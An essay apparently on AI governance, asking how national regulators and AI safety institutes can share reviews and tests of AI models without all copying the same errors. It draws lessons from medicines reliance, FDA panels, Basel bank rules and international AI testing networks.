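One study of whether some sets of rules catch failures that others miss is hard to interpret. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 AI incidents against two European laws and an American voluntary framework. They classed 9.8% of the incidents as failures under at least two of the three, and concluded that having several frameworks does not automatically provide a safety net. But they classified the incidents largely by searching reports for keywords,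 and many companies may have followed the rules without leaving a public trace. The small overlap could also mean that each framework catches problems the others miss. The study also doesn't compare the decisions of regulators that reviewed the same product, because it only compares rules.

Adding more authorities doesn't remove shared errors. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, predicts that the risk from correlated errors persists however many decision-makers there are. The variance formula gives the same result. If the errors of N authorities have correlation ρ, the share that err varies as much as it would among N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent authorities. In the example with shared evidence, ρ is about 0.47, so by this measure ten authorities are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and a hundred would be equivalent to only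 2.1. An eleventh review of the developer's file would therefore add very little, but a test that produced new evidence could reveal a mistake that all ten had made.

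## How can authorities rely on each other without sharing every mistake?

Authorities can share most of the work of a review and still catch some of each other's mistakes if each checks something the others have not and is free to act on what it finds. The table compares seven ways to arrange this.

| Remedy | Does it add separate judgments? | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a foreign review but keeping the decision | Only if the follower checks something itself | Faster approvals in South Africa, effect on mistakes unknown | A few skilled reviewers |
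| Publishing methods, results and dissent | No, but followers can tell how far to trust a decision | Mostly theory | Some details could help attackers |
| Deciding before seeing other verdicts | Yes | FDA panels disagreed more often once members voted at the same time | Several full reviews |
| Dividing tests by type of risk | Only if at least two teams test each risk | Three joint tests by AI institutes | Coordination, and access to the models |
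| Fixed review dates | Yes, if followers bring new evidence | Bank rules that stayed in place after loans had changed | Repeated work |
| Permitted departures from a shared rule | Yes | An untried proposal for bank rules | Some countries may weaken protection |
| An international body | Yes if it does its own tests, but it could become one more leader | None, because it doesn't exist yet | A new institution that needs access to models |

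### Keeping the decision at home

The World Health Organization (WHO) encourages medicines regulators to rely on one another. Its draft guidance, *Good reliance practices in regulatory decision-making for medical products* (2020), lists six principles: universality, sovereignty of decision-making, transparency, respect for national and regional law, consistency and competency. Sovereignty is the most relevant to herding. IFPMA, the drug industry's international federation, notes in *Best practices for unilateral reliance for initial marketing authorization* (2025) that a regulator using a foreign review stays fully accountable for its own decision and may decide differently from the foreign regulator.

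Reliance is also supposed to free staff for work that no foreign agency can do. WHO's final guidance, *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021), gives the examples of watching for side effects, checking what is on sale and overseeing local manufacturers and distributors. This work can produce evidence that the leader doesn't have. If the agency cuts the freed staff instead, it saves money but doesn't gather that evidence.

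The right to disagree is of little use to an agency that has no evidence of its own. The agency can sign every decision itself, as WHO advises, and still copy another authority each time. It may also lose the ability to do its own reviews, because reviewers who spend ten years reading foreign reports get little practice in writing them. Doing a few full reviews each year would maintain those skills and show how often the agency would have disagreed with the authority it follows.

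Followers also need to choose their leaders well. WHO assesses regulators' performance and lists those that others can use as a reference. IMDRF's guide for medical device regulators includes questions for evaluating a possible leader. Such evaluations are a better basis for choosing a leader than its size or speed. But if every small agency picks the same regulator from WHO's list, their errors will be more alike than if they had chosen different ones.

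### Publishing the dissent

A follower can weigh a decision much better if it knows how close the decision was. Suppose a leader asks nine experts whether an AI model is safe. Each expert is independently right 70% of the time, and the model is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe. If all nine vote that it is safe, it almost certainly is. If they vote five to four that it is safe, the four votes against cancel out four of the votes for, and the model has only a 70% chance of being safe.

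Suppose a follower then runs its own test, which is also right 70% of the time, and gets an unfavourable result. If it knows the vote was five to four, it puts the chance that the model is safe at 50% and has good reason to investigate. If it knows only that the experts approved the model, it starts from about 90%, because that is how often a majority of nine is right. Its own test lowers this to 80%, so it approves the model.

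Canada's AI safety institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, but withhold details such as successful attacks on a model's safeguards and test questions about weapons, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A foreign regulator could still use an evaluation published this way.

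### Deciding first and comparing afterwards

Publishing a leader's reasons can make herding worse if followers read them before forming their own view. The FDA dealt with this problem by having panel members vote simultaneously and explain their votes afterwards. Regulators could similarly record their decisions in confidence, release them on the same day, and then revise them after reading each other's reasons.

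Not every country has to do its own review. If each regulator is independently right 70% of the time, the majority view among five is right 84% of the time, compared with 90% among nine. Five regulators could therefore do separate reviews and the rest could follow the majority, which would achieve most of the accuracy of nine reviews with only five. The gain over a single review is smaller if all five regulators rely on the same evidence from the developer.

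Authorities can still judge independently when one country tests first. In September the White House wanted American officials to see new models before British testers did. The British could still reach their own verdict if the Americans kept theirs private and the developer delayed the release until the British had finished. The main drawback is the delay, which would be hard to justify for a model that fixes urgent security flaws.

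### What have the AI institutes done together?

Authorities can also divide the testing by type of risk, so that one institute tests for hacking and another for help with biological weapons. This lets each institute specialise, but the others then follow its judgement on that risk. A second institute testing for the same risk by a different method could catch some of what the first one missed.

The best-known attempt to share AI testing is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States set it up in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. It has published three joint tests. The second tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).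 The third tested AI agents in areas including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, with the work split by area, according to the Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that three members of the network, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests in the third exercise. That is better than leaving the subject to one institute, but the exercises were meant to improve testing methods, and the network did not use them to approve or refuse any model. Their clearest lesson is that automated scoring is less reliable in some languages other than English, which an institute testing only in English would not have discovered. The United States controls access to most of the leading models, but it is not among the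 nine participants that the AI Security Institute lists for the third exercise.

In July 2026 the network finished its first guide to good practice, which covers how to choose tests, get a model to show its full abilities, keep records and make results comparable. The guide builds on a document from the US standards agency NIST. Earlier that year, NIST (2026) wrote that the network's preliminary consensus reflected many of the American institute's efforts, and that the institute would keep advocating for US interests in the network.

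If institutes in Nairobi and London use the same method, they can compare their results more easily, but they may also overlook the same danger, especially if the method came mostly from one country. The network could reduce that risk by agreeing on what evaluators should report while encouraging them to use different tests.

### Did uniform bank rules spread one mistake?

In *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* (2019), Yale law professor Roberta Romano makes the most developed case against sharing rules too closely. She argues that the Basel rules on bank capital turned an American mortgage problem into a global one. Under those rules, a bank needed $80 of capital to lend $1,000 to a business, $40 to lend it to a homeowner, and only $16 to buy $1,000 of highly rated mortgage securities. The $40 required for a $1,000 mortgage could therefore support $2,500 of these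 securities, and banks in many countries had the same incentive to buy them.

Romano notes that banks held more of these securities on average than insurers, pension funds or hedge funds, which the Basel rules didn't cover. Foreign institutions also sponsored close to half of the $1.2 trillion in short-term debt funding such assets in January 2007. These facts fit Romano's argument but don't isolate the effect of the rules. Banks also held mortgage securities because they created them and had to wait for buyers, and Romano accepts that banks might have herded anyway. In a lecture reported in the Global Network for Advanced Management's *Is Making Banks Follow the Same Rules a Bad Idea?* (2015), Romano said only that "maybe" the crisis would otherwise have stayed in the United States.

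Some shared rules are safer than others because they leave firms free to make different choices. Romano thinks a simple limit on how much a bank can borrow would not push banks into the same investments, because the limit does not depend on what they own. Similarly, a shared duty to report AI incidents leaves developers free to choose different safeguards, whereas a rule that requires one safeguard exposes everyone to that safeguard's flaws.

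Romano proposes letting countries depart from Basel under supervision. *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, an earlier article, sets out the procedure. A country proposes a departure, and other regulators review it. If they approve it, they monitor its effect on the global financial system and withdraw permission if it makes a crisis more likely. For example, a country might replace the risk weights with a borrowing limit and require banks to issue debt whose holders would be among the last to be repaid.

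### A race to weaker rules?

The main objection is that governments would use this freedom to set lax rules to attract banks. *Regulatory Competition in Global Financial Markets* (Ringe, 2016) reviews evidence that banks move money to countries with weaker regulation. Before the 2008 financial crisis, Britain's financial regulator openly promoted its "light touch". If a lightly regulated bank fails, people in countries with stricter rules may suffer too.

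The United States, Britain and Switzerland, by contrast, departed from the post-crisis Basel rules because they wanted tougher ones, according to GlobalCapital's *What happened to the dream of consistent regulation?*. Ringe also cites research finding that light regulation alone does not attract banks, because they look for secure property rights and strong protection for lenders as well.

Ortino, in *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance*, describes a common view, almost the opposite of Romano's, that the Basel rules failed because countries applied them unevenly and nobody could force them to do better. Ortino adds that the rules themselves required too little capital, partly because governments were protecting their own banks. This could be true even if Romano is right, because banks can have too little capital and also hold too many of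 the same assets.

A natural compromise is to set a common minimum and let each authority be stricter, but it isn't always obvious which rule is stricter. Suppose a country replaces the risk weights with a flat requirement of 5%. That is tougher on a bank that holds mostly government bonds, which needed no capital under the old weights, and easier on a bank that holds mostly business loans, which needed 8%. Romano would have a panel of regulators judge whether the new rule is safe enough. The panel would then be a new leader, and it might reject unusual ideas. It would leave more room for national judgment if it considered only the danger to other countries.

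Countries may copy a standard even when they are free to adapt it. *Mind the gap* (Beck, Jones and Knaack, 2019) finds that many regulators in developing countries adopt Basel banking standards unchanged despite substantial costs and risks, partly because they worry about reputation and competition.

In AI, a common minimum standard is most justified for decisions that affect every country, such as whether a developer may publish a dangerous model's weights.

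### Making followers look again

Even a sensible rule can become wrong as the thing it regulates changes. Romano notes that when regulators wrote the first Basel rules in the 1980s, it was reasonable to treat mortgages as safer than loans to small businesses. By the mid-2000s lenders were giving mortgages to people with poor credit, but the rules still gave mortgages a low risk weight. Changing that weight would have required agreement among many countries.

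A fixed review date makes each follower reconsider its decision without waiting for the leader. This works best if the authorities' dates differ. Suppose ten authorities have approved the same product and each reviews it every five years. If they all review it on the same date, the average time from a fault appearing at random to the next review is two and a half years. If they space their reviews six months apart, the average is three months. The other nine benefit from the earlier review only if the authority that finds the fault tells them.

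A review adds nothing if the follower only checks that the leader still approves. The law could require the follower to report what has happened in its own country since the last decision, including complaints, accidents and changes to the product. For AI, major updates are a better trigger for review than a fixed schedule, since a model may change many times in five years. Reviews also take staff time, and if approvals lapse automatically, a backlog at the agency could force a safe product off the market.

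### The Finnish and Norwegian proposal

In September 2026, Finland and Norway launched a call for stronger control of the most advanced AI models. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. By 25 September, 26 countries had joined, but not the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

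The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution", which is much less than an agreement to create one. The institution could set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when models reach certain levels of ability.

Such a body could reduce shared mistakes or spread them, depending on which of these jobs it did. If it had its own testers, it could find faults that national authorities had missed. If it mainly wrote standards, every country that adopted them would share their gaps. If it could also veto the release of model weights, it might prevent a disaster that a single permissive country would otherwise allow, but it could block a safe model for everyone.

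Collecting incident reports may be the most useful job to start with, because authorities can do it without agreeing on which models are dangerous. Suppose a hospital model contributes to one suspicious overdose in each of twelve countries. Each country may treat its case as bad luck, but a body that saw all twelve would have good reason to investigate. Schwab and colleagues cite research that found neither California's frontier AI law nor the EU AI Act has a way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments and AI companies meeting in Paris on 9 November promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities and to share warnings about serious incidents.

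Access to models would be harder to arrange. Schwab and colleagues cite Anton Leicht's argument that international agreements cannot bind an American government that treats control of its AI industry as a strategic necessity. A body without American or Chinese support could still test published models, but it would need developers' cooperation to test the rest.

### What could a small country check?

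A country with five AI specialists can't repeat a frontier developer's safety tests, but it can check whether the results hold in that country. France's AI institute advises evaluators with few resources to ask first what decision their work will inform and which results would change it, then run light tests and test further only where they find a warning sign.

For a hospital model, the team could first confirm that it is the version the leader reviewed. It could then ask local doctors to check the model's advice on 300 past cases, including notes that mix two languages. Two doctors who each checked ten cases a day would need 15 working days. If the model made a dangerous mistake in 1% of such cases, the doctors would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If it made one in only 0.1% of cases, the chance would be 26%, so the country would still need hospitals to report problems after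 they started using the model.

The specialists could also repeat some of the leader's own tests, if they had access to the test materials. Suppose the leader ran 100 tests and got five results wrong. A country that repeated ten tests at random would have a 42% chance of including at least one of the five. If ten countries repeated the same ten tests, their combined chance would still be 42%. If each repeated a different ten, together they would cover all 100.

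Neighbouring countries could organise this together. Norway plans to make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). It has also agreed to work more closely with Britain on AI security, as the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out. The Nordic and Baltic countries could leave most tests for hacking and biological weapons to larger institutes such as Britain's, and run tests in Norwegian, Finnish or Estonian themselves.
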